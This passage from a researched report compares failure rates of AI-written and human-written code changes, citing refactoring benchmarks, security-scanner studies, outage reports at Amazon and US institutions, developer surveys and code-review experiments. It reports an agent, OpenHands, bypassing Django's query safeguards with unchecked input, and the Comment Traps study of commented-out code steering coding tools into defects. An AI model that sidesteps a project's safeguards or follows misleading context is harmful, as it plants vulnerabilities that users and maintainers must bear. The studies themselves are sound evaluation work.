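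For each hunk, their software rebuilt the code before and after the edit and turned both versions into syntax trees, which are structured outlines of a program's functions, classes and inputs. It then searched for 17 patterns, such as a deleted function or a changed input, and flagged 3,538 patches. Two of the researchers independently checked a random sample of 94 flagged patches; one confirmed 90 and the other 88. The researchers report no similar check of unflagged patches, so the number of missed breaking changes is unknown.

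The breaks are only "potential" because the detector can't tell whether any other code uses the altered function. If an engineer changes `process_user` and updates every call to it, she has broken nothing in her own program, but the detector would still flag the patch. It might also mistake a moved function for a deleted one, since it examines each hunk separately.

The detector would not flag the sketch.dev error, because changing `break` to `continue` leaves every function's name and inputs unchanged. The study therefore measures how often authors change the parts of a program that other code can access, not how often they write a wrong statement.

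### Rates by task and by agent

| Task | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Speed improvements | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All | 3.45% | 7.40% |

Ferdous and colleagues call agents riskier at maintenance, meaning refactoring and chores, and safer at writing new code. Agents' refactoring patches were about 1.5 times as likely to be flagged as people's, and 2.3 times as likely as the agents' own feature patches. Speed improvements don't fit this contrast, because the study counts them as new code, yet agents' were flagged at more than four times the human rate. The paper gives neither significance tests nor the number of patches for each task, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

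The overall human rate depends mostly on patches that add new features. No other task had a human rate above 5.32%, so the average could reach 7.40% only if at least 86% of human-written patches added features.

People's pull requests were also much larger, averaging about 36 patches compared with 5 for agents. The detector flagged at least one patch in 21.18% of people's pull requests and 11.3% of agents'. If those percentages refer to the pull requests left after filtering, each affected pull request had an average of nearly 13 flagged patches for people and about 1.5 for agents. A limited number of large redesigns could therefore account for much of the human rate.

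Among the agents, Claude Code had the highest rate at 5.10%, followed by Cursor (4.20%), Devin (4.09%), Copilot (3.04%) and OpenAI Codex (2.62%). These figures are not adjusted for differences in the work each agent received. They are also reported by tool rather than by model, and the same tool can run several models.

The researchers also compared patches by a confidence score attached to each pull request. Patches that scored 10 had a rate of 3.16%, not much below the 3.94% for those that scored 8. They conclude that high confidence is no reason to relax review. However, nearly every pull request scored 8 or more, and the researchers do not explain how the agents produced the scores.

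### What agents do when they refactor

*Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same collection to examine which kinds of refactoring agents perform. The researchers analysed 14,998 commits to Java projects with a tool that compares syntax trees and recognises 103 kinds of refactoring, and found 51,412 instances.

Agents and people refactor in similar ways. In commits whose description mentioned a refactoring, 52.4% of agents' edits changed only the outside of a function, class or field, such as its name, compared with 54.9% for people in an earlier study. A slightly larger share of agents' edits changed only the inside of a function (27.6%, compared with 24.4% for people). Agents' most common edit was renaming a variable, which made up 7.6% of their edits, compared with 3.3% for people.

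Moving a class is closer to the sketch.dev edit. Such moves made up 5.3% of the agents' refactorings, although five commits contained almost a third of them. Horikawa and colleagues did not test whether the moved classes still behaved the same way.

Many of these edits are breaking changes even when done correctly. For example, renaming a public function breaks any outside code that uses the old name. The higher rate that Ferdous and colleagues found for agents' refactoring may therefore partly reflect which refactorings the agents did, rather than how well they did them.

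More than a third of the refactorings (36.6%) were in commits whose descriptions did not mention refactoring. For example, an agent fixing a bug may also rename nearby variables or split up a function. A team that checks only pull requests labelled "refactoring" more carefully would miss these edits, as would a study that sorts pull requests by label.

Project maintainers merged 86.9% of the pull requests in this sample, so they found most of the work acceptable, but a merge doesn't prove that a change preserved the program's behaviour. OpenAI Codex made 89% of the commits, so the results mainly describe one agent.

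### How often AI refactoring changes behaviour

Direct tests of behaviour give better evidence. In the fuzzing test described earlier, up to 35% of a model's refactorings changed the behaviour of small Python programs. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* also reports that the programs' existing tests missed about 22% of these changes. The failure rate was about 26% whether models were asked for simpler or faster code, and it was higher for longer programs than for single functions.

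*FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gave 60 tasks to agents running six much newer models, all released between June and September 2026, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent had to make existing code faster without changing anything a caller could observe. Hidden tests compared the results, error messages and other outputs of the original and rewritten code, and a single mismatch counted as failure.

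When agents edited code in its original language, 86.5% of their attempts passed every check. Pass rates were much lower when they rewrote code in another language, at 65.0% for modules (median 186 lines) and 32.6% for packages (median 1,420 lines). Across all tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (80.0%), GPT-6 Astra (79.4%) and Claude Opus 5 (78.9%) had the highest pass rates, and Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest (57.2%).

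Many of the failures occurred in rare cases. One agent rewrote a program that handles network addresses. The new version passed 1,564 of 1,567 checks but broke some obscure rules about dividing a network into parts. A reviewer could easily miss such an error because the code works for nearly every address.

The failure rate of one in seven does not show that models have improved since the fuzzing test, which used different programs and a different kind of check. The rate also does not apply to every refactoring, because making code faster often requires a new algorithm, unlike renaming a variable. Human experts' solutions passed every check, but the researchers used them as reference solutions, so this result does not show how often an ordinary engineer would fail.

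Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *SWE Refactor Bench*, where agents had to move whole projects to a new language, framework, platform or build system. Eight models made 520 attempts with various settings. The agents completed the move in 340 attempts, and 88 of those passed all the fixed checks, which averaged more than 6,000 per project.

The researchers then gave each of the 88 to six other coding agents, which each had an hour to find an input that the old and new versions handled differently. The agents found one for 60 of the 88. A difference counted only if a test passed on the original version, failed on the new one and gave the same result three times.

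Some of these differences were as small as one character. A Go program accepted a comma as the decimal separator in a time, as in `21:59:43,10`, and treated the value as a date, but an agent's Zig version treated it as ordinary text. In another project, an extra space in a request sent an upload to a different part of the program.

The fixed checks also found small mistakes with visible effects. On one website, four models each failed only one of 21,769 checks, the same one each time. The original site's home address ended in `/#/`, but in the new versions it ended in `/`, which broke existing bookmarks and shared links.

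Moving a whole project is a much bigger job than most refactoring, so these failure rates do not apply to an ordinary pull request. The results show that different models can make the same mistake. A second model may therefore catch fewer of the first model's errors than it would if their errors were independent.

### Traits of patches with security flaws

Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) compared models with people on the same tasks, which Ferdous and colleagues could not do. They used SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests with the changes developers made in response. They had Llama 3.3, an open model, attempt more than 20,000 of these tasks and gave it the files the developers had changed.

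The researchers ran three security scanners on the code before and after each patch. They kept a new warning only if at least two scanners flagged the same file and a researcher agreed that the danger was real. This left 135 vulnerabilities in Llama's patches and 12 in the developers'. Even Llama's patches introduced vulnerabilities in fewer than 1% of the tasks.

The gap of 11 to 1 may be too large. The developers' patches were the final versions that their projects had accepted, while nobody had reviewed or corrected Llama's. The gap also depends heavily on the filtering. The scanners gave 1,440 new warnings about Llama's patches and 1,398 about the developers', but only 185 and 17 remained after the researchers required two scanners to agree. When the researchers checked 60 discarded warnings by hand, they found six cases of new insecure code, four of them in developers' patches. That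 sample is too small to correct the totals, but it shows that the filter discarded warnings about real flaws in code by people as well as by models.

On a test set of 2,294 tasks, GPT-5.4 nano, a small commercial model, introduced 3 vulnerabilities and developers introduced 2, which are too few to rank them. Four agent systems were tested on the same tasks, and at least three of them used Claude models from 2024 or early 2025. OpenHands introduced 44 vulnerabilities, 35 of them in three tasks, while the other three systems introduced between 2 and 4 each.

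The trait most consistently associated with vulnerable patches was the number of files changed:

| Average per patch | Llama 3.3, vulnerable | Llama 3.3, all | OpenHands, vulnerable | OpenHands, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files added or changed | 1.72 | 1.25 | 344 | 11.4 |
| Lines of Python generated | 1,740 | 2,218 | 1,219 | 1,591 |
| Complexity of the code | 2.88 | 3.02 | 4.02 | 4.51 |

In all six systems, vulnerable patches changed more files on average, though four of the systems had too few vulnerable patches for a firm conclusion. The method may partly explain this pattern, because each extra file is another place where two scanners could report the same warning. The pattern also does not show that spreading an edit over several files causes flaws, since a difficult task may both require changes in more places and be harder to do safely.

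Llama's vulnerable patches contained fewer generated lines, but this does not mean that small diffs are more dangerous. The researchers had told Llama to write out each file in full, so the line count mostly reflects file length. Neither code complexity nor edits to configuration files were consistently associated with vulnerabilities across the systems. Project size and number of contributors had no significant association with the number of vulnerabilities.

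### Can misleading text near an edit steer a model?

The sketch.dev engineers thought that a comment beginning with "continue" had led their model to write the wrong word. In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea with commented-out code, which is code disabled by turning it into a comment. They used the coding tools GitHub Copilot and Cursor, each with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models date from 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

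The researchers collected 1,000 Python files in which a scanner had found a defect. They cut out the faulty lines, put them back nearby as a comment, and asked the tool to fill the gap. An invented example looks like this:

```
# connection = connect(server, check_certificate=False)

[the tool writes the missing code here]
send(connection, password)
```

The commented line has no effect when the program runs, but the tool can read it and repeat the unsafe setting.

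Without the faulty commented-out code, the tools recreated the original defect in 394 to 589 of the 1,000 files, depending on the tool and model. Adding it increased the number in every combination of tool, model and comment position, by an average of 21% to 25%. The largest increase was 58%, when Copilot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 416 defects to 658. The tools produced fewer defects when the commented-out code was harmless, so the presence of a comment does not fully explain the increase.

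Defects still increased when the researchers deleted the second half of the commented code, so the tools were not simply copying it. Marking the code as vulnerable did little to help. Telling the tools not to refer to it reduced defects by 5% to 22%.

This makes the sketch.dev engineers' explanation more plausible, since text that never runs can influence what a model writes. But the experiment excluded comments in ordinary English, and the tools had to write missing code, whereas the sketch.dev model had the original to copy. Copilot's defects increased by less than 14% when the comment came before the gap, where the sketch.dev comment was, but by more than 43% when it came after.

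### Comparing error rates fairly

People decide which tasks to give to agents. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 24.9% of agents' pull requests involved refactoring, compared with 14.9% of people's. Comparing rates within each kind of task helps, but two refactorings can still differ greatly in difficulty. For example, an engineer may redesign the public functions herself and leave renaming variables to an agent.

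People also filter and correct what agents write. A user can discard a bad attempt before anyone else sees it, and reviewers can ask for changes afterwards. The study that Horikawa and colleagues cite found that 45.1% of agents' pull requests needed fixes after review. A pull request that started with an agent may therefore include a person's corrections, so error rates for these pull requests measure the combined work of agents and people.

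The "human" group has the opposite problem, because somebody who pastes in code from a chatbot may leave no trace of it. Suppose that models wrote 30% of the patches that Ferdous and colleagues attributed to people, and that these had the same rate of breaking changes as the agents' patches. The true human rate would then be about 9.1% instead of 7.40%, and for refactoring about 3.3% instead of 4.36%. The wrong labels would therefore hide part of the difference in both cases, although agents have the lower rate in the first and the higher rate in refactoring.

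A breaking change also doesn't necessarily lead to an outage, because it often causes an obvious error as soon as somebody builds or tests the program. By contrast, the faulty statements at AT&T, Apple and sketch.dev left the code's interface unchanged. None of these studies followed the changes into production to count the outages they caused.

The evidence therefore does not show that AI-written changes are generally safer or more dangerous than human ones. Agents probably changed public functions less often per patch than humans did in the projects that Ferdous and colleagues studied. Their higher rate in refactoring is a reason for caution, but its size is uncertain. The studies evaluated the newest models on set tests, not in the comparisons of pull requests, and the refactoring tests do not include a normal human error rate.

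There is better evidence about which mistakes models make. Besides mishandling rare cases, they often leave a change unfinished. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench ProMax*, tested agents on 170 real refactorings that changed an average of 11.5 files. The best model completed 41.2% of them, and failed attempts consistently changed fewer files than the developers had. *SWE-Refactor* (2026) likewise found that nine models had particular trouble with refactorings that combine several steps. A diff does not show the files that a patch should have changed but didn't. *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (2026) recommends testing a refactoring and checking its effects across the whole project before adopting it.

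Models also sometimes replace a project's own safeguards with a simpler method. In one task that Sajadi and colleagues studied, the web framework Django generated invalid database queries. The developers fixed this by removing the sorting instruction that caused the error. OpenHands bypassed Django's query system and wrote its own, which put field names into the query without checking them and could have let an attacker insert commands. Llama's patches included 39 cases in which the program might run a user's text as code, compared with one in the developers' patches.

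## Incident reports and surveys on AI-assisted changes

On 5 March 2026, Amazon's website and shopping app went down for nearly six hours, and customers couldn't check out, view prices or open their account details. The company blamed an erroneous "software code deployment", according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The outage was one of four serious incidents at Amazon's online store within a week, and it started a public dispute over whether AI tools were making Amazon less reliable. Repository studies can't settle a dispute like this, and companies publish little of what they know about their own outages.

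### Amazon's retail outages

The Financial Times saw a briefing note for a meeting of Amazon's retail engineers on 10 March. Under "contributing factors", the note listed "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". It did not specify which incidents the group would discuss. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the newspaper saw two versions of the note. The first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of the previous year, but somebody deleted that reference before the meeting.

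Amazon published a correction stating that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed its own systems for letting the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. It also pointed out that the Financial Times had corrected some of its original claims.

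The two accounts conflict less than they seem to because Amazon's correction covers outages within about a week, while the deleted reference covered a pattern going back months. The correction therefore doesn't rule out other AI-assisted incidents before March. The deletion doesn't prove there were any, since an editor may remove a claim because it is embarrassing or wrong.

The wiki incident involved an AI-assisted change, but it provides no evidence about the quality of AI-written patches. A reviewer might have stopped the change, but only if they knew the wiki was out of date.

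The two sides also disagree about what Amazon did next. Amazon denied to Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, and said in its correction that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. Business Insider reported a 90-day safety reset in which two people would review changes. According to Roytburg, CNBC obtained documents in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, promised "controlled friction" in releases to the most critical parts of the shop. A review rule for everyone's changes would be consistent with Amazon's denial, which concerned only people using AI tools.

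Amazon says its cloud division added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access, after the December 2025 incident involving its coding agent Kiro. The Stack reports that a senior employee told the Financial Times there had been two "small but entirely foreseeable" outages in which engineers let an agent resolve a problem without intervening. Amazon calls the claim of a second outage entirely false.

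Amazon has also said it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that the company provided no data that outsiders could use to check this. Even a confirmed rise in outages would be hard to attribute to AI tools, because Amazon laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, and losing people who know a system can also make it less reliable.

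### Hurried security patches in November 2026

AI can also contribute to an outage by finding a security flaw that somebody then hurries to fix. In mid-November 2026, a series of failures hit American banks, airlines and government agencies within a week. Three anonymous sources told the Washington Sun that bank executives and the National Security Agency (NSA) had privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI were to blame. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the newspaper's report.

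The amount of patching has grown. Stanciuc cites a Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier. According to Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

Engineers have to hurry because attackers have similar AI tools. Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells automated security testing, told Reuters that emergency patches reach core infrastructure within hours, often without a full test cycle. Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) explains that these patches also tend to alter components that everything else depends on. Amit Shah, head of an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees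 a recommendation but not the systems the patch affects.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it varies greatly between the outages:

| Service | Date | Cause given by the operator | Evidence of a rushed security patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 12 November | defect in a July update | none |
| US air traffic control | 13 November | incompatible network equipment | none |
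| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | software bug in a hardware system | claims by a senator's office and anonymous sources |
| NSA's classified network | 17 November | scheduled maintenance | claims by a senator's office and anonymous sources |
| Apple's online services | 17 November | internal update | none beyond the timing |

Microsoft, which denied that AI was involved, traced its outage to an update that was already months old. The detailed explanation of the air traffic failure doesn't involve a security patch either. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) gives the first account by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A contractor, L3Harris, had been installing a new router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. About 1,000 connection attempts then hit the network every four to five seconds and destabilised older equipment, which disrupted radar and radio at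 17 of the country's 22 main control centres. Flights could not depart for nearly five hours. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked the El Dorado site and a radar site in Texas that was also sending excess traffic.

*New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that L3Harris later found that two types of router were incompatible and that moving a circuit from copper wire to fibre had made the problem worse. The head of the FAA told Congress that the cause was a new router on a flawed fibre line, according to *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (Associated Press, 2026). This resembles the earlier cases in which an ordinary operational change exposed an existing weakness.

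The evidence that rushed patches caused outages is stronger for the banks and the NSA, though still indirect. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA outage and the banking outages. JPMorgan blamed a software bug in "an on-premise hardware system", which neither confirms nor rules out a recent patch. Bussewitz and Sweet (2026) report in *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* that its spokesman said the problem affected other banks only in their transactions with Chase. A week later, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed recent banking glitches on real-time AI cybersecurity patching, according to *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026). Moynihan is a named source, unlike the Washington Sun's,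 but he gave his explanation in an interview rather than a post-incident report.

The NSA described its outage as "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a possible link to a series of software upgrades. Scheduled maintenance may include security patches, but the NSA's description of it as "routine" does not suggest an emergency.

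American officials seemed to disagree about whether the outages had a common cause. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them "different in their causation", while Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, pointed to the many organisations patching and upgrading at once. Both can be right, because several organisations under pressure to patch quickly could make unrelated mistakes.

Delaying a patch is also risky. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. He expects the number of fixes to fall once organisations have worked through the underlying flaws. Reuters reports that of about 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or 1.4%. That suggests many patches could wait for proper testing, but engineers can't be sure which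 flaws attackers will choose, and some flaws may have escaped exploitation because people patched them quickly.

There is no public evidence that a language model wrote the faulty change in any of these cases. AI may have increased the number of urgent changes that people or other software wrote. More time for testing might prevent an outage caused by such a change, but better AI-written code would not.

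### More changes at the same failure rate

Outages can become more common even if the average change is as safe as before. The expected number of outages is the number of changes multiplied by the share that cause one. Suppose a company releases 10,000 changes a month and, as at Meta, two in a thousand cause an outage:

| Changes per month | Share causing an outage | Outages per month |
|---|---|---|
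| 10,000 | 0.20% | 20 |
| 15,900 | 0.20% | about 32 |
| 15,900 | 0.126% | about 20 |
| 30,000 | 0.10% | 30 |

In the second row, the company releases 59% more changes and has 59% more outages, although each change is as risky as before. To get back to 20 outages, it has to cut the failure rate by more than a third. In the last row, each change is half as likely to cause an outage, but the company releases three times as many, so users still experience 50% more outages.

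The 59% is the rise in average throughput over a year. CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for other companies' software, found it by examining more than 28 million workflows, or automated runs, according to daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*. Most of the increase came from the top 5% of teams. For the median team, activity on feature branches, where engineers develop new work, grew by 15%. If releases grew at the same rate, the company in the example would go from 20 outages a month to 23. These figures are only a rough guide to the growth in releases, because a workflow is not the same as a release and CircleCI's income depends on companies running builds and tests.

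The same calculation applies to security fixes. If every fix had an equal and independent chance of breaking something, going from 170 fixes to 1,400 would multiply the expected number of breakages by about eight. But Microsoft combines its fixes into a monthly update, so customers don't necessarily have to install eight times as many updates. Instead, each update contains more changes and is more likely to include a harmful one.

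AI may make ordinary changes larger as well as more numerous. *AI Impact Brief*, a vendor's page, quotes researcher Laura Tacho's view that the added risk comes from larger batches of changes rather than from bad code. If she is right, counting outages per change would make AI look riskier than counting them per line of code would.

These differences explain how an engineer and a manager can disagree while looking at the same records. The engineer may be right that AI-written changes fail no more often than human ones, while the manager may be right that the service has had more outages since the company adopted AI and that the same few people must now handle all of them.

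### What the surveys measured

The best-known survey comes from DORA, a Google research programme that studies how organisations develop and release software. DORA collected responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals around the world and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. The survey ran from 13 June to 21 July 2025, according to DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). RedMonk (2025) reports that nine in ten respondents used AI at work, for a median of two hours a day.

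DORA asks people about their teams' work and looks for associations between the answers. According to *AI Impact Brief*, DORA estimated in 2024 that each 25% increase in AI adoption came with a 1.5% fall in throughput (how many changes teams deliver) and a 7.2% fall in stability, meaning more failed releases and unplanned repairs. By 2025, respondents who used AI more tended to report higher throughput, but they still tended to report more instability.

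The finding about instability is somewhat more credible because Google sells AI coding tools and has a reason to emphasise their benefits. But an association cannot show that AI caused the instability, since a company under pressure to release quickly might both adopt AI and skip tests. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA's work with developers, told TechTarget that there is always pressure to move faster and that stability comes second. His summary in *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) is that AI improves throughput but often reduces stability. DORA also describes AI as an amplifier, which magnifies the strengths of well-run organisations and the problems of struggling ones. If that is right, an average effect of AI on reliability would describe neither group well.

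*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a later personal blog post, attributes larger figures to a 2026 DORA report on the return on investment from AI: a 242% rise in incidents per pull request, a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents, and a modeled increase in the change failure rate from 5% to 6%.

These figures can't all describe the same set of teams. A 242% rise in incidents per pull request means the rate became 3.42 times as high. For monthly incidents to rise by only 60%, the number of pull requests would have to fall by more than half, yet the post also reports that teams completed more tasks. The figures may come from different samples or different ways of averaging. The modelled increase from 5% to 6% is a relative rise of 20%, far below 242%. Readers can't rely on the 242% as a realistic estimate of the added risk per change without knowing how it was calculated.

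### Why 81% of companies is not a failure rate

In July and August 2026, Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies that develop critical software with complex code. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% said their organisation had, in the previous six months, suffered a production incident or outage linked to its use of AI coding tools.

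This is the share of companies with at least one such incident, not the share of changes that failed. A company that releases enough changes will almost certainly have an incident, however careful it is. If each company made 100 AI-assisted changes in six months and 1.65% of them caused an incident, about 81% of companies would have at least one. The share would be about the same if each company made 10,000 changes and about 0.017% of them caused an incident. The survey result is therefore consistent with failure rates that differ by a factor of 100.

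It also needs a comparison with changes written by people. Large companies release many of those, and probably nearly all of these companies had an incident linked to one in the same six months, but that would not show that human-written code is more dangerous than AI-written code.

The phrase "linked to" is also ambiguous. One leader might count only outages caused by code a model wrote, while another might include those caused by bad AI advice, as in Amazon's wiki incident, or by an agent that changed a setting. Leaders also depend on what their engineers tell them, and an engineer may find it easier to blame a tool than a colleague. But some AI-written code is unlabeled, so leaders may miss incidents it caused.

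Other answers in the survey suggest that AI could lengthen outages even if its code fails no more often. Leaders estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their engineers fully understand it, and engineers who don't know the code may take longer to find the fault during an outage. And 93% said that an AI hallucination, a confident but false answer, had led to a wrong diagnosis of a problem's root cause. A wrong diagnosis could prolong even an outage that started with a human mistake.

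Respondents also said their engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code, and 79% reported that releases were no faster than before AI. The hours are managers' estimates of other people's time. Undo benefits if customers believe that debugging has become the bottleneck, but the answers may still be accurate.

### Data that would settle the question

A company could answer much of the question by keeping a record of every change, including harmless ones. For each change, it would note whether a person or a model wrote the code, whether AI gave advice or carried out the release, and whether the change fixed a flaw that AI had found. It would also note the type of task, the diff size, the importance of the service and the checks the change passed. Reviewers of each outage would then identify the changes that contributed to it, preferably without knowing who or what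 had written them.

Incident reports would prevent much of the confusion described above if they recorded separately whether AI wrote the change, gave advice or found the flaw. Amazon's wiki incident would then count under advice, and an outage caused by a hurried human-written patch for an AI-found flaw would count under discovery, so neither would count against AI-written code.

Such records would not solve the problem that people choose which jobs to give to AI. A company could reduce this problem by introducing a coding agent to its teams in random order over several months and comparing teams that have the agent with teams still waiting for it. Outages per change would show whether individual changes had become riskier, while outages per team per month would also reflect any increase in the number of changes. The length of each outage matters too, because a team might have more outages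 but recover faster.

The study would have to be large because outages are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.2% to 0.3% at the usual level of statistical significance, it would need about 39,000 changes in each group. Detecting a rise from 0.2% to 0.22% would take about 820,000 in each group. Changes by the same team are not fully independent, which increases the number needed.

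Few companies release that many changes, but Meta does, and it already traces outages to diffs and distinguishes AI-written diffs from human ones. It could publish outage rates for both, broken down by type of task, without running a new experiment. The rates would still reflect differences in how people assign work, but they would give the public measurements to use alongside the current evidence, which is mostly anonymous briefings and managers' recollections.

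## Studies of what code reviewers catch

In 1976, Michael Fagan reported that formal inspections could find up to 80% of a program's errors before testing began. Kamalı and colleagues describe the method, which IBM used on many projects. A small team met face to face under a trained moderator and worked from written checklists, and the code could not move on until somebody had verified every correction.

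Later research found that inspectors spotted most defects while reading alone to prepare, and that holding a meeting made no significant difference to detection. Pull request reviewers also read alone, but without the meeting, checklists and separate preparation stage that Fagan's inspectors had, so his figure is a poor guide to what reviewers catch today.

### What reviewers comment on and what they miss

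Most of the changes that authors make during a review concern the structure or documentation of the code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites a classification in which only about 15% of the changes corrected how the code worked. A long discussion is therefore weak evidence that somebody has checked the logic. The figure doesn't prove that reviewers miss defects, since most diffs may not contain any.

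In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four short pieces of code, three of which contained between two and four known bugs. Some engineers left no comments even on the faulty code, so the researchers required later participants to leave at least one. They counted the comments but did not measure how many of the bugs the comments identified.

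The order of files, which is alphabetical in popular review tools, also affects what reviewers catch. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and Çalikli, 2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files near the top received more comments, even after allowing for differences such as the number of added lines. The researchers then ran an experiment that switched the positions of the faulty files. Position made no difference for one type of defect, but the odds of finding another type were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first.

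The odds of finding a defect are the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it. If half of the reviewers found a defect when it was in the first file, a 64% reduction in the odds would mean that about 26% found it when it was in the last. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) restates the result by saying that bugs in the first file are 64% more likely to be found, but in this example they would be 89% more likely. It also notes that comments measure reviewer activity rather than defects caught, and it looks for a link between a file's position and later bug fixes.

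A long diff can hide errors partly through their position, since a diff with more files has more code near the end. Complexity can also hide errors. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment in which 385 developers reviewing proposed revisions accepted more incorrect ones when the code was more complex. Neither result gives a number of lines beyond which review stops working.

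An eye-tracking study that Khojah and colleagues cite found that reviewers who spend longer looking at faulty code find more bugs. It is unclear which causes which, because a reviewer who notices a bug will probably stop to examine it.

### Whether people are more careful with AI-written code

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, and 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request than a human-written one. If doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written pull request, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. Respondents also said they were less willing to accept test coverage as sufficient evidence for AI-written code and more likely to work through critical cases themselves.

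Khojah and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. Some passages were labelled as written by a language model, but people had written all of the code, so any difference came from the label. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by about 5 seconds (a third) for one six-line passage and 15 seconds (60%) for a complex 25-line passage.

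Many participants said they read the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements don't support this. Short jumps between the points where the eyes rest suggest close, line-by-line reading, and the label did not shorten the jumps. The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their reviews, so some of the extra time may have been spent comparing it with the code. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure how many people found them.

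Twelve participants looked for different problems in code labelled as AI-written. Those who trusted AI more tended to look for poor style, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. One test manager expected AI to make fewer logical errors than people and gave labelled code little attention unless there was time to spare. A reviewer who does this could easily miss a `break` that had been changed to a `continue`.

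Butler and colleagues added a note to some commit messages at Microsoft saying that the author had used AI. The note had no detectable effect on how engineers rated the code or how many comments they left. In a study at a Chinese technology company, by contrast, reviewers who had not adopted AI rated AI-assisted authors as less competent. The results may differ because 97.8% of the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code themselves. Some of them may also have overlooked the note. They did rate identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was labeled as a junior engineer's work.

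Only two of the experiments measured anything close to catching errors. In the study that Rahman and colleagues summarise, 385 developers were about as likely to accept a revision whether it was labelled as a person's or an AI's. In a much smaller study of 28 students, telling participants that a model had written the code increased some kinds of checking and improved some aspects of their repairs.

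Rahman and colleagues also cite studies of real projects, which found that reviewers go through more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code, but that many pull requests from agents receive no human review. People's stated caution is therefore a poor guide to how much checking AI-written code gets, and there is only slight evidence that caution helps them find more errors.

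### Why a move hides an altered word

The engineers at sketch.dev reviewed the change that took down their service but missed the altered word. In a passage quoted in flyingpenguin's *Let AI Dangle*, they say they missed it because the edit was small compared with the code move around it. They add that this kind of error had caught them out long before language models existed.

A diff normally prints the new version of a line directly below the old one, but moving the line to another file separates them. If an 80-line block moves with one word altered, the diff shows 160 changed lines, and 158 of them exactly match a line in the other copy. To find the two that don't, the reviewer has to compare the copies line by line, possibly with several unrelated files between them.

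The engineers wanted better tools for this. They complained that Git, which most teams use to store and compare versions of their code, detects a move with edits "at the file level, but not at the patch hunk level".

### What Git can display

The complaint is partly right. According to its manual, Git can treat a deleted file and an added file as a single renamed file if they are similar enough, by default at least 50%. It then shows only the lines that differ. Rename detection works on whole files, so it doesn't help when a block moves from one existing file to another.

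However, Git has been able to colour moved blocks since 2017. Beller (2017), in *diff.c*, the note that accompanied the new feature, explained that checking whether somebody had moved a block without modifying it could be "quite tedious". A reviewer can turn the feature on with this command:

```
git diff --color-moved=dimmed-zebra
```

Git then looks for blocks of text that the diff deletes in one place and adds in another. In the simplified version of the sketch.dev code, it would classify the deleted lines like this, with words here in place of colours:

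```
[moved]    -        if error:
[moved]    -            # continue with other installations
[moved]    -            log(error)
[deleted]  -            break
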